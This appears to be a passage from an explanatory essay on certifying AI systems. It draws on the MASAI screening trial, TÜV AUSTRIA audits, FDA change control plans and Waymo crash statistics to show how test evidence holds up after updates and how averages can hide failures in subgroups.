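The main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include tumours that the readers missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under the standard method. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that the AI-supported method was no worse within the 20% limit, but not that it reduces these cancers.

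The 76 additional cancers found at screening are a likely benefit, though some may never have caused harm. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. Both results come from Swedish radiologists using one AI product, and a hospital with less experienced readers could get different results.

### What auditors found in lower-risk systems

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and inspection company, has turned this kind of evaluation into a general audit. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes the first audit catalogue, which covered only low-risk applications that learn from labelled examples. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version and the mistakes auditors have encountered. The certificate is TÜV AUSTRIA's own and doesn't replace the assessment the EU's AI Act requires.

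An applicant needs a definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. The definition must include a procedure for drawing the samples, so that an outsider could repeat the test.

Suppose a classifier must be right in more than 90% of cases, and it gets 94 of 100 test cases right. A classifier that is right exactly 90% of the time would have an 11.7% chance of doing at least that well, so the result isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 188 right out of 200, also 94%, that chance falls to 3.2% and the classifier passes.

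Auditors often found that the data were inadequate for a sound test. Some developers had put images from the same video into both the training and test sets. Others had trained and tested only on data from German-speaking countries, though they meant to sell the product across Europe. Others had used image filters to imitate difficult operating conditions instead of photographing them. Some had noticed systematic errors in unusual cases but ignored them because the overall score looked good enough. In a few projects, a simple set of rules could have done the job without machine learning.

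These are mistakes in ordinary engineering practice, and an auditor can find them without understanding the model's weights. Finding them also doesn't require a large test campaign, which may be why audits are useful even where the permitted failure rate is too low to measure.

### Which evidence survives an update

Schweighofer and colleagues point out that a statistical test applies only to the exact parameters tested. A retrained network may even lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But developers don't have to start again from nothing:

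| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Intended use, hazard analysis and performance limits | Still valid if the use and the surrounding system stay the same |
| Procedures for collecting and labelling data | Still valid, but new data need their own checks |
| Proof about a monitor that holds whatever the network does | Still valid if the monitor and its connections stay the same |
| Measured accuracy, sensitivity or failure rate | Developers must measure it again |
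| Proof about the network itself | Developers must prove it again |
| Service record of the old version | Supports the development process, but isn't a measurement of the new version |

The FDA lets medical device manufacturers agree in advance on how they will test changes to a device, in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can release a change that follows the plan without a new application. Other significant changes still need a new application, and the manufacturer can't use the plan to give the device a new medical purpose.

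Suppose the manufacturer of an eye-screening device wants to add a second type of camera. The plan could require testing the retrained model on 300 patients with the disease, photographed with the new camera, and a lower confidence limit for sensitivity above 85%. If the model doesn't meet that requirement, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The FDA has judged the test method but not the retrained model, so the arrangement depends on the manufacturer following the protocol honestly.

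Repeated tests give a bad model repeated chances to pass, so Schweighofer and colleagues propose a fallback procedure that divides a fixed risk of wrong approval among successive versions. With a total risk of 5% and five planned versions, each starts with 1%. To show an error rate below 1%, the first version needs 459 cases without an error, instead of the 299 needed at a 5% risk. If it passes, its 1% is added to the second version's share, and the second version needs 390. If it fails, its 1% is lost and the second version also needs 459. Each version also needs fresh test cases if developers have studied the errors on the old ones.

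Car fleets can quickly collect new evidence about common outcomes. Based on the human crash rates that Waymo uses, a new software version would need about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, or 14 million without a serious one, to show that it does no worse than average drivers. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it can reach even 14 million, but only after passengers are riding with the new software. For deaths, a fleet that changes its software every few months may never collect enough miles on one version. The EU rules help with such comparisons by requiring the car to store the software version with every recorded event.

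### Failures hidden in an average

A system can pass a test of average performance and still fail badly for one group. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a factory where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. An inspection system that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly is 80% accurate on a random sample. If testers draw equal numbers of each colour, the system's accuracy drops to 50%.

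An average over patients can hide a model's poor performance in a small group even more completely. Suppose a model finds 180 of 200 people with a disease, a sensitivity of 90%. The disease looks different in ten of the 200, and the model finds only five of those ten. Checking this group separately gives a sensitivity of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. Ten patients are too few to show whether the model is nearly useless for this group or only somewhat worse.

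Waymo's results by city show that a small group can also look better than the evidence justifies. In Atlanta the fleet had no serious-injury crashes, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same 8.6 million miles. If Waymo were only as safe as human drivers, it would still have had a 15% chance of recording none.

The usual reply is to set a minimum performance for each group and test enough people in it. At 138 patients with the disease per group, ten groups need 1,380. If a device must pass in every group, one that is inadequate for any of them has at most a 5% chance of approval, even without a correction for multiple tests. But a good device with an 80% chance of passing each test has only an 11% chance of passing all ten if the results are independent, so developers need even larger samples.

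A list of patient groups can be incomplete, just as a list of flying conditions can. The MASAI researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, so their trial can't show whether the AI system works equally well for women of different ethnic backgrounds.

An authority can limit a device's approval to the groups with enough data, much as an aircraft operator restricts a detector to clear weather. This protects everyone else from an untested device, but under the benefit criterion it is also a loss for them if the device would have worked. They keep the existing test, which missed about a quarter of the cancers in the MASAI trial.
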